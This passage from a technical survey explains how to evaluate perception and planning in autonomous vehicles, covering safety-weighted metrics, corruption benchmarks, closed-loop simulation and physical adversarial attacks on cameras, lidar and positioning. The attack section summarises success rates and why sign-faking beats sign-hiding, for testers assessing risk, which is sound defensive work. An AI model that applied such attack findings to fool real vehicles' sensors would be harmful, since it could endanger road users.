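where the *e*ᵢ are average errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes of the matched objects.

These metrics don't depend on where the ego vehicle is going. In the ten-car scene, each missed car lowers recall by 10 percentage points. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane therefore lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Similarly, a phantom car directly in front of the bumper lowers precision no more than one 30 metres behind.

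### Comparing the planner's two plans

One remedy is to let a planner determine which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. Given a map and a set of objects, it outputs a probability for each 0.3-metre square of road that the ego vehicle might occupy over the next four seconds or so. They ran it once on the true objects *o*\* and once on the detected objects *o*, and measured how far the two predictions diverged:

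$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t}\sum_{x} p(x_t \mid o^*)\,\ln\frac{p(x_t \mid o^*)}{p(x_t \mid o)}$$

The name stands for planning KL-divergence, after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Perfect detection gives zero.

In a simplified example, the car can be in only two positions at one future moment, short of a pedestrian or past her. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping short. If the detector misses her and that probability falls to 10%, the score is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car and the probability falls only to 88%, the score is about 0.002.

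Philion and colleagues tested this by deleting five vehicles at a time from real scenes. NDS hardly changed with which vehicles they deleted, while PKL rose when the vehicles were close or fast. They also showed people 75 pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked differently, and asked which in each pair was more dangerous. The answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is modest evidence, because some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured perceived danger rather than collisions.

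A more basic limitation is that the formula measures whether the plan changed, not whether it got worse. A detection error that makes the car needlessly cautious can score as badly as one that makes it reckless. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) addresses this by constructing plausible versions of the true scene and calculating how much more risk the vehicle's plan carries in them than in the perceived scene. It leaves a closed-loop test of the method to future work.

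Any such score also reflects the faults of the planner used to compute it. If a planner ignores people half hidden behind vans, the score doesn't penalize a detector for missing them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends verifying the planner first and comparing only scores computed with the same planner. Planners can differ greatly even with perfect perception. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes closed-loop tests in which two planners received the true objects. PDM-Closed drove 89.7% of the test events without an at-fault collision or other failure, while Diffusion Planner drove 56.8%. Better detections helped PDM-Closed with all three detectors tested, but Diffusion Planner with only two.

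*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with removing objects one at a time. If two vehicles each justify hard braking, the planner still brakes hard when either one is removed, so each miss looks harmless even though missing both could cause a crash.

Pham Cong and colleagues also turn the procedure round. Instead of removing known objects, they insert a hypothetical one at each location and record where it would change the planner's action:

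$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

Here *S* is the set of detected objects, *π* the planner, and *o*ₓ an imaginary object in state *x*. For a simple braking controller, *Z* is a corridor ahead of the car that lengthens with speed. If the car is already braking as hard as the controller allows, *Z* is empty. The resulting map is used to choose which parts of the camera image to process at high resolution, but a tester could also use it to decide where a missed object should count.

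### Which objects could matter

A tester without a planner can give each object a weight that combines its distance, its time to collision, and whether its path leads to a collision. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) introduces precision and recall weighted in this way, and *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) sets out the three factors.

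Suppose that in the ten-car scene the car ahead has a weight of 1 and the other nine have 0.1 each, for a total of 1.9. A detector that misses only one of the nine has a weighted recall of 1.8/1.9, or 95%, while one that misses only the car ahead has 0.9/1.9, or 47%. Ordinary recall is 90% for both, so the difference comes entirely from the weights, which someone has to choose.

Distance alone is not enough to weight perception errors well. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that a given probability of perception failure harms safety more on open road than in an intersection at high speed, but less at low speed. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection in one score, because an error in locating the lane can change which objects are critical. For pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, *Scenario-Independent Criticality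 Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides a separate measure and a dataset whose labels account for motion.

Reachability analysis gives a more principled way to decide which objects to leave out. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) explains its strictest form, which models a game between two vehicles to determine whether the ego vehicle can avoid a collision whatever the other one does. If it can do so with room to spare, a brief failure to detect the other vehicle matters little.

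Kaul and colleagues use a cheaper version. They surround each vehicle's predicted position with an ellipse that grows with time, and keep an object only if its ellipse overlaps the ego vehicle's within five seconds. With their settings, the half-length and half-width in metres after *t* seconds are

$$\ell(t) = 2.25 + 1.25\,t^2, \qquad w(t) = 0.9 + t^2$$

After three seconds each ellipse is 27 metres long and nearly 20 metres wide, so the ellipses of vehicles several lanes apart can overlap. This filter removed few errors, keeping 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the phantoms. A tighter test moves each vehicle's outline along one predicted path. It kept only 2% of the missed objects and 1% of the phantoms, but it can exclude a collision that becomes possible when someone turns. Neither test uses a map, so neither distinguishes an oncoming car in its own lane from one drifting out of it.

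Weighting can change which detector looks best. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) bases its zones on responsibility-sensitive safety, the safe-gap rule described earlier. Of its four reported sets of results, the one with the highest recall, 0.50, has a safety score of 0.47, while another with a recall of 0.35 has a safety score of 0.58.

A detector can find an object but put it in the wrong place. If it places a truck a metre too far away, the planner brakes late, while the same error in the other direction only makes the planner cautious. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that rewards boxes for covering the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle and placing it no farther away than it is. Averaging this score with the nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives NDS-USC. On nuScenes, PGD and BEVFusion,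 two detectors with strong results on the usual scores, looked weaker on this test.

### How hard the car would have to brake

Kaul and colleagues put errors into physical units. For an object ahead at steady speed, the constant braking that just avoids a collision is

$$a = \frac{(v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{obj}})^2}{2\,\big[R - (v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{obj}})\,\tau\big]}$$

where *R* is the distance to the object and *τ* the reaction delay, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The formula applies when the ego vehicle is the faster of the two. They solve a slightly longer version numerically when a missed object is accelerating or braking.

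For a missed object, the maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value of the deceleration *a* in any frame of the miss. For a phantom object, the false speed reduction (FSR) is the average *a* multiplied by the time the phantom lasts, which is roughly the speed the car would lose for no reason. The four severity classes, in increasing order, are safe, moderate, critical and imminent. An MDR of 4 metres per second squared is critical, and anything above 6 is imminent. The corresponding FSR boundaries are 2.5 and 5 metres per second.

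A detector on a car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) might miss a stopped car ahead, or report one when the road is clear. In this example, the data has two labelled frames a second, as in nuScenes. For simplicity, *R* here is the clear gap.

| Error | Frame-by-frame count | Effort score | Class |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Stopped car missed from 40 m to 20 m | 5 misses | MDR 2.9 m/s² | Moderate |
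| Stopped car missed from 40 m to 10 m | 7 misses | MDR 7.1 m/s² | Imminent |
| Phantom car reported from 40 m to 25 m | 4 false detections | FSR 3.5 m/s | Critical |
| Phantom car reported once, at 25 m | 1 false detection | FSR 1.1 m/s | Moderate |

Missing the real car for one more second adds only two misses to the count but more than doubles the braking needed. On a dry road the car could still stop in time. If rain limited its braking to 4 metres per second squared, it would hit the stopped car at about 15 mph, and the tester could estimate the cost of that impact from the injury curves and prices described earlier. Braking for the phantom slows the car by about 8 mph, which is dangerous only if someone is following closely. MDR and FSR have different units, so adding them would require deciding how many needless slowdowns are as bad as one emergency stop.

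Swerving is the other way out. Kaul and colleagues calculate the sideways acceleration needed as

$$a_\perp = \frac{2\,\Delta y}{(t_{\text{coll}} - \tau)^2}$$

where Δ*y* is the sideways distance the car has to move and *t*₍coll₎ the time until the collision. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, with half a metre to spare, need 2.3 metres between their centres. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed until it swerves, that takes a gentle 1.6 metres per second squared when the stopped car is 20 metres away. At 10 metres it takes 9.4, well above the 5 that Kaul and colleagues treat as the limit.

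The ego vehicle doesn't need to swerve to avoid a car parked 3.5 metres to the side. But the braking formula ignores sideways position, so a missed parked car would get the same 7.1 when the ego vehicle came within 10 metres of it. Only the filter can remove such cases, and the ellipse filter rarely does. Of the missed cars in nuScenes whose MDR was critical or worse, roughly 90% were off the ego vehicle's path, with median sideways distances above 20 metres.

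Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three detection-and-tracking systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another labelled driving dataset. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their severity thresholds. For cars in nuScenes, counting false detections would wrongly favour AB3DMOT over CenterPoint, because it produced fewer phantoms (36,239 against 40,172). But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and their total FSR was about 50% higher.

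That was the only one of the four comparisons, which cover cars and trucks on both datasets, where total FSR ranked the systems differently from a plain count of phantoms. Total MDR ranked them in the same order as recall in all four. So far the effort scores have been more useful for deciding which errors to examine first than for choosing a detector.

Some of the numbers are also physically impossible. The worst phantom had an FSR of 200 metres per second, or about 450 mph, which is equivalent to braking at ten metres per second squared for an entire 20-second scene. A real car would have stopped long before, but the recorded car never reacted to the phantom, so the formula kept adding braking. MDR has a different bias at close range. Kaul and colleagues measure *R* to the object's centre without adjusting for its length, so a 4.5-metre car is at least 2.25 metres closer than the formula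 assumes.

A score computed without a planner can also overstate the effect of a perception error on driving. The matching rule treats a box 2.1 metres from the true position as a miss, although a planner could probably handle that error. The tracker may keep track of an object through a few missed frames, and the planner may already be slowing for something else. Kaul and colleagues accept that their scores can't replace closed-loop tests and recommend using the scores to find failures worth a closer look.

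### Agreement with collisions in simulation

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison with collisions in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight lidar detectors, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and put all 16 versions into the same driving system. Each version drove 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how closely each score tracked the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The scores in the last two rows compare the path planned from true objects with the path planned from detected ones.

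| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---:|
| AP weighted towards nearby objects | 0.955 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.770 |
| Distance between the plans' end points | 0.653 |

The plain scores did better than you would expect from the critique of them, and the planner-based scores did worst. Philion and colleagues' PKL was not tested, so the result counts against simple measures of plan difference more than against PKL. Weighting by distance was the simplest change and gave the best result.

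These results call for caution because half-trained detectors are worse at nearly everything, and that alone makes any sensible score correlate with collisions. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the scores on the same drives in which the collisions happened. They used only one planner, and another might depend on different objects.

A later test also supports the weighting, but the usual scores did worse in it. Liao and colleagues report correlations with simulated collision rates of 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for NDS-USC. In both studies, a score with a simple correction for what is near the car, or for which side of a bounding box is wrong, did better than the standard score.

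Pham Cong and colleagues ran a smaller closed-loop test of their planner-guided method on 155 CARLA routes, with three runs of each. The method averaged 3.07 unnecessary hard-braking events per run, compared with 3.97 when the detector processed the whole image at the same high resolution. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs (about two) with the planner-guided method and 1.1% (about five) with whole-image processing, too few to establish a difference.

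No one seems to have tested the effort scores against collisions in a comparable way yet. For now, distance-weighted scores have the best evidence for comparing detectors, and testers can use planner-based and effort scores to select individual errors for closed-loop simulation.

### End-to-end models

All these scores need a list of detected objects, which some end-to-end models still produce. Liao and colleagues changed the training of SparseDrive, one such model, to penalise errors on the near side of each object more heavily. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of its plans on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its NDS also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a tester who relied on NDS would have rejected the version with the lower collision rate. This was only an open-loop test, though.

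When a model doesn't output the objects it detects, the tester can only score its plan. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares plan scores on recorded data with closed-loop driving scores for eight methods. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant relation to closed-loop performance. A combined score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which covers both safety and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance.

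The collision part of that combined score predicted the closed-loop score much less well (0.45) than the progress part did (0.83), because nearly all the methods were close to the maximum collision score. But the closed-loop score rewards reaching the destination as well as avoiding crashes, so a plan score that predicts it well may still predict collisions poorly.

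## Testing against bad weather, sensor faults and attacks

The scores in the previous section depend on the conditions in the recordings, which are often good. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* that KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, consists mainly of clear-weather scenes. A perturbation test can cover other conditions with little effort. The tester simulates fog, blur or a dead camera in recorded data and measures how much worse the system performs.

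### Setting up a perturbation test

The tester first lists the disturbances the vehicle could meet. For cameras, these include rain, fog, snow, darkness, glare, blur and dirt on the lens. For lidar, they include missing points, false points and dead beams. A camera may also fail completely, or a knock may shift a sensor so that its data no longer line up with data from the other sensors (miscalibration).

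Each disturbance then needs severity levels, usually three or five, which mean more if they correspond to something physical. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, set their two fog levels to match visibility of about 500 and 100 metres. To imitate fog, rain or snow in lidar data, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, keep each point with probability

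$$P_{\text{surv}}(d) = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where *d* is the distance to the point and *α* sets the severity. With *α* = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres survive but only 37% of those at 50 metres, so distant objects fade first.

Testers have to keep the scene fixed to measure the effect of a disturbance, because rainy drives differ from sunny ones in traffic and speed as well as weather. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore ran the model on the same clips with and without each disturbance. They applied each disturbance to all cameras at once and reset the model's random seed before every run.

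Test reports should give results for each severity level as well as the average, because an average can hide a large error at one level. In the camera tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, one disturbance produced a mean squared steering error of 0.65 averaged over five levels. The error at the highest level was 2.56, so the other four averaged only about 0.17. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) blanks out whole camera views and covers parts of others, but it tests its sensor corruptions only at level 3, so its results don't show the severity at which performance collapses.

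Tests with missing camera images can also reveal a weakness in collision rate as a safety measure. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), an end-to-end model's planned paths on nuScenes collided 0.09% of the time with every camera working, 0.22% with only the front view and 1.83% with blank images. The rate with blank images is probably so low because most recorded roads are clear for the next few seconds. A car driving without camera images would do much worse on a real journey.

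### Relative robustness

The simplest measure is the drop from the clean score, in percentage points. A relative measure divides the corrupted score by the clean one. ImageNet-C, a 2019 test for image classifiers, popularised fixed corruption types at five severities. It divided a network's errors by those of an older reference network, so that corruptions that are hard for every network did not dominate the average. RoboBEV and Robo3D later brought corruption benchmarks to 3D perception, according to *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026).

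For planned paths, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, define a mean corruption collision score:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\bar c_{\text{corrupt}}}{\bar c_{\text{clean}}}\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{n}\right)$$

Here each *c̄* is the average collision rate over three seconds, *n* is the number of test frames, and *n*₍invalid₎ is the number of frames with no usable path. Counting invalid frames matters for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and often write the path as text. A score of 100% means no change. The paper's benchmark, RoboDriveBench, applies six sensor corruptions and five text corruptions to 250 nuScenes scenes (5,689 frames).

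The collision rates of UniAD, an end-to-end model, under darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur were 0.35%, 0.52%, 0.69%, 0.56%, 0.59% and 1.18%. They average 0.65%, which is five times the clean rate of 0.13%. The same calculation for three other models, leaving out the term for invalid paths, gives:

| Model | Clean | Average corrupted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.65% | 5.0 |
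| VAD-Base | 0.22% | 0.52% | 2.4 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.56% | 0.96 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14% | 0.18% | 1.3 |

OpenEMMA is the most robust of the four models by this ratio, but its plans collide more than four times as often as UniAD's on clean data and about three times as often as RoboDriveVLM's on corrupted data. A high collision rate on clean data improves a model's ratio, so the ratio should always appear beside the clean and corrupted collision rates.

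The penalty for invalid paths can also mislead. When hostile text was added to the instructions, RoboDriveVLM produced no usable path in 2,916 frames, over half the test, yet its MCC was 101%. Its remaining plans collided less often than usual, which cancelled out the penalty.

### Current benchmarks

Researchers usually test detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, corrupted versions of two standard datasets. nuScenes-C has 27 corruption types at five severities. Song and colleagues report that under combined fog and snow on KITTI-C, their detector, RoboDistill, had an average precision of 86.71% for cars, compared with 62.58% for an earlier detector, LoGoNet. But they had pretrained part of RoboDistill on images with every type of corruption in the benchmark. The result shows that such training works, but it is weak evidence of how the detector would handle disturbances nobody anticipated.

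*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trains its network on clean data only, which makes for a fairer test of how it handles unexpected conditions. Accuracy fell further when camera and lidar were both corrupted than when only one was. Bad weather tends to corrupt both, so tests that corrupt one sensor at a time probably understate its effect.

Averages over weather types can hide opposite results. On nuScenes-C, the detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) scored 1.7 points higher than a rival in rain and 0.8 higher in strong sunlight, but 0.5 lower in fog and 1.9 lower in snow. These differences nearly cancel out in the average, though the lower snow score would matter to a buyer in a snowy country.

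Tests of end-to-end models are still mostly open-loop. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports average collision rates of 0.17%, 0.16% and 0.17% for its planner in nuScenes-C snow, rain and fog, about twice its rate of 0.08% on clean data. The older SparseDrive's rates were 0.30%, 0.31% and 0.36%. *PriorEye* (2026) adds handprints, fingerprints and other marks to camera images in the NAVSIM planning benchmark.

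There is less evidence from closed-loop tests. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a method that adjusts a network while it is driving. Under the heaviest camera noise, the method improved the driving scores of all five models tested in simulation. But the test covered only ten routes, and where the method had several versions, the paper reports the one that scored best.

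A vision-language model whose accuracy drops only slightly on corrupted images may not be relying on the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that most such models answered questions about driving scenes almost as well from corrupted images as from clean ones, while people did much worse with the corrupted images. Many of the models also did about as well when the image was completely black. They may have guessed the most common answer, since "going ahead" is correct in most scenes. A black image is therefore a useful control, because if the score barely changes, the test can't measure how robust the model's vision is. Mammen and Mammen (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five newer models on four sets of driving questions and found less uniform effects, with changes in accuracy and confidence that depended on the model,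 the data and the corruption.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo R1, which outputs a path and a written reason for it, on 1,996 clips. Under the heaviest noise, its average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, but in 71% of clips the planned path differed by more than 5 metres from the one planned without noise. The 5-metre figure appears to be a norm over all 64 points of the path. If so, it corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres (5/√64) at each point, which is still enough to matter beside a parked car. The average distance rose so little because some paths moved closer to the human driver's and others moved further away.

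When the written explanation changed, the path moved about five times as far as when it stayed the same. A changed explanation could therefore be a useful warning, although a car on the road has no clean image to compare with.

### Attacks on sensors

An attack is a deliberate disturbance. To judge one, a tester needs to know what the attacker controls, such as the surface of a sign or a transmitter near the car, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker, unlike a black-box attacker, knows the network's inner workings. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also separates targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong output, from untargeted ones, which aim for any wrong output.

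Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how errors would have to pass through a modular driving system to affect the vehicle's motion. The table shows simplified versions of a few of these paths.

| Attacker controls | What errs | Condition for the error to spread | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings on a sign | Camera detector | No map record of the sign | Traffic violation |
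| False lidar returns | Object detector | Lidar outweighs the other sensors | Needless braking |
| Loss of real lidar returns | Object detector | Lidar outweighs the other sensors | Collision |
| False satellite signals | Positioning | Satellite data outweigh the other sensors | Leaving the road |

Many attacks fail in the third column. Sensor fusion combines cameras, lidar and radar, so if an attacker fools one of them, the other two may still correct the error. To succeed, an attack also has to cause an error about something near the car, and the error usually has to last for several frames.

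Published success rates often apply only to narrow conditions. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports hiding objects from a moving car's lidar in 167 of 200 attempts (83.5%), but from within 4 metres and at less than 10 km/h. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) induced position errors above 4.2 metres, more than a lane's width, in three lidar-based positioning programs. Such an error could lead a planner to steer the car off the road, though checking the position against satellite data or lane markings might prevent this.

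### From a fooled network to a moving car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that hide stop signs, both on detectors alone and on a full driving system. They filmed altered signs on a real road and recorded how often four detectors found them at each distance. They fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective attack fooled its detector 71% of the time, but none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

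Where the misses happened explains much of this result. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, or about four frames at ten frames a second. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all four is 0.096⁴, less than one in 10,000. Once the tracker has picked up the sign, it can keep following it even if the detector misses it in later frames.

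The assumption of independence makes the car look safer, because the simulation dropped detections at random within each distance band, whereas a real detector's misses can cluster. The finding also applies only to attacks designed without considering the rest of the car. When Wang, Luo and colleagues designed attacks that accounted for braking distance and tracking, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

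*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In a much broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four models from best-selling brands. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had any effect, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Those two worked every time.

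The cars commonly remembered a sign, once detected, until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If there are *n* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability *q*, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^n, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

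With *q* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and plants a fake one 97% of the time. The memory that protects the car when a real stop sign is hidden also makes it more vulnerable to a fake one. The tests used driver-assistance systems and measured whether the car registered the sign, not whether a driverless car would have run it.

### When feedback makes an error worse

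An error can also grow as the car drives. If a disturbance turns a car one degree off course at 20 km/h, the car drifts sideways by about 10 centimetres a second. The next image then comes from the wrong position, and the network may handle that view less well, so the drift grows. An open-loop test would not show this growth.

Zhang and colleagues describe another way a falsely detected vehicle can make the car brake. At medium range, the false vehicle may be too far away to trigger braking by itself. But if it appears to move steadily over several frames, the prediction software can project its path into the car's, and the planner brakes hard.

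Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the net effect of camera and lidar disturbances on a real car. They applied 72 disturbances to recorded data, then added those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. One system they tested was a small network that steered from camera images. The other used conventional clustering to find objects in lidar data and had a separate planner.

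Offline results were a weak guide to failures on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56, and for the lidar system the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40. None of the five worst camera settings offline was among the five worst on the road. Some cases went in opposite directions:

| Disturbance | Offline effect | On the road |
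|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Camera: artificial raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three severities |
| Lidar: reduced point density | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the highest severity |

Steering error here is the mean squared error, averaged over the severity levels. Parked vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared in the data. This flickering may have caused the lidar failures by keeping the planner from settling on a path, even though the overall detection rate stayed high.

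The study included only 119 runs on the vehicle, with few repeats of any setting, so chance accounts for some of the disagreement. The camera network had trained on the same street, and both systems are much simpler than a robotaxi's. Still, results at the two levels differ in both directions, so a tester can't correct an offline score by scaling it up or down.

### Artificial weather and real weather

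Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested the car in real conditions. The camera system had completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but with real raindrops on the windscreen it failed all three runs, covering at most 61% of a slightly longer route. It failed eleven of twelve runs with rain, mud, glare or a wet road. After further training on artificially disturbed images, the network completed all twelve. Artificial effects were therefore useful for training even where they had poorly predicted the car's behaviour.

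Different simulations of the same weather also give different results. Averaged over the severity levels, the share of detections the lidar system kept ranged from 35% to 96% across four snow models and from 77% to 95% across three fog models. The gentlest fog model was physically based but too slow to run on the car. The harshest, a crude approximation, made the car fail at every severity. Testers who report that a system "passes in fog" therefore need to name the fog model, and preferably include a comparison with recordings of real fog.

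### How often the disturbance occurs

A severity level has no probability attached. When a benchmark averages five levels, it treats a whiteout as being as common as a light flurry. Suppose that snow makes up 2% of driving and the rest is clear. UniAD's open-loop collision rate would then be

$$0.98 \times 0.13\% + 0.02 \times 0.69\% \approx 0.14\%$$

which is about 9% above the clean rate, while its benchmark average is five times the clean rate. The 2% is invented, and a real estimate would also need the mix of severities and the speeds people drive at in snow. These belong in the base distribution.

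Worst cases are easily mistaken for everyday risk in the same way. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe their mildest noise level as typical of a camera sensor, and it had no significant effect on average path error. The large shifts at the heaviest level tell an engineer where the model breaks, but give no indication of how often that will happen. (A later section covers searches for the most likely failure.)

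An operator can also keep the cars parked in dense fog, provided that something detects the fog. *DRIVE-C* (2026) tests this kind of detection with 12 types of camera corruption, each at several levels of severity. A baseline network's score for the camera's health fell steadily as severity increased for only six of the 12. The score barely changed for snow and sensor noise, so it would have given little warning of them.

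These objections about probability don't apply to deliberate attacks. A particular pattern of stickers on a stop sign has practically no chance of arising naturally, but once somebody puts it there, every passing car encounters it. A risk estimate calculated from the base distribution would be close to zero, which is too low for cars on that street. Cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on hundreds.

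Testers can split the risk from attacks into the rate of attempts, the chance that an attempt causes a collision, and the harm done. Vehicle-level tests can estimate the chance that an attempt causes a collision for a stated distance, speed and level of attacker knowledge. The rate of attempts depends on people's motives and may jump once someone publishes a working method, so past road data are a poor basis for estimating it. Reporting attack results separately, as conditional on an attempt, is better than averaging them with results for rain and fog.

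## Running the whole system in closed-loop simulation

Engineers train most end-to-end models to imitate what a human driver did in recorded scenes. Human drivers rarely stray far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from half a metre to one side. Guan and colleagues explain that a model that drifts off the human's path reaches situations that are rare in its training data, where its mistakes build on each other. This is one reason a small steering error can grow in closed loop.

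### Why open-loop and closed-loop rankings disagree

A short calculation shows how fast mistakes can build up. Suppose a planner makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step while the situation is familiar and, in the worst case, at every step after its first mistake. Over *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

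A 20-second rollout at ten decisions a second has 200 steps. If *ε* is 0.001, an open-loop test records 0.2 mistakes on average, because it puts the car back on the human's path before every decision. In closed loop, the average can reach about 20 in the worst case, but a planner that recovers well stays close to 0.2.

A planner that ranks higher in open-loop tests can rank lower in closed loop if it doesn't correct its errors. Suppose a lane leaves 85 centimetres of room on each side of the car. Planner A drifts left by 5 centimetres a second and never corrects. Planner B weaves up to 30 centimetres off course but always returns to the centre. At the end of a three-second open-loop plan, A is 15 centimetres from the human's path and B may be 30 centimetres away, which would rank A first. In closed loop, A leaves the lane after 17 seconds, while B stays in it.

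An open-loop test can even reward a planner that has no view of the road. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) recount in *DriveSafer* that two small networks with no camera or lidar input, AD-MLP and Ego-MLP, matched human paths on nuScenes better than the leading models of their time. Most cars continue what they are already doing for the next few seconds, so a car's current motion predicts its path well. The NAVSIM benchmark, which checks whether each plan would hit something or leave the road, is better at revealing the weakness of such models. A network without camera or lidar input scored 65.6 out of 100 there, against 83.4 for UniAD. But its no-collision score was 93.0, not far below UniAD's 97.8, because most scenes contain little to hit.

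Two current models ranked differently on recorded driving and in closed-loop simulation. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) compared SparseDrive with DiffusionDrive, which refines a few typical paths into a plan. DiffusionDrive had the lower collision rate on nuScenes recordings, 0.079% against 0.094%, but the higher rate on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts another vehicle in the car's way, 37.5% against 28.0%. The two sets of scenes also differ in danger, so closed-loop feedback may not explain the whole reversal.

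The results on Challenger, an open-loop test with hostile vehicles, come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. Further training on Challenger-style scenes cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate on Challenger from 1.67% to 0.63%, the best result of any version. In NeuroNCAP's closed-loop tests, the same version collided in 38.8% of runs, slightly more than before the further training. In Challenger, the recorded car passes close to the hostile vehicle without reacting, so a planner can score well by not reacting either.

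### Creating the sensor data

A closed-loop simulator repeats one cycle several times a second. The planner chooses a path, and a controller and a physics model move the car along it. The other road users also move, and the simulator creates sensor data for the car's new position.

CARLA creates its images with a video-game engine. Rendering takes little compute, and the tester controls everything, including the weather and the moment a pedestrian steps out. Building the streets takes the most work. The simulation is least accurate in how things look, and Geng, Du and colleagues argue in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) that the images look too artificial for testing models trained on real recordings. Researchers therefore usually train a separate version of a model for CARLA, and the results apply to that version. *DriveE2E* (2025) makes the simulation more realistic by copying real intersections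 into CARLA and adding traffic recorded by roadside sensors, but the images still come from the game engine.

A simulator can also reconstruct a scene from a real drive. NeuroNCAP uses a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. HUGSIM and NVIDIA's AlpaSim use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Both methods produce images that look much more like camera images but take more computation to render. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on 30,894 AlpaSim episodes in 34.5 hours on eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs). That is about 32 GPU-seconds per episode for simulation and training combined, even after they cut the planner's decisions from ten a second to two to reduce rendering.

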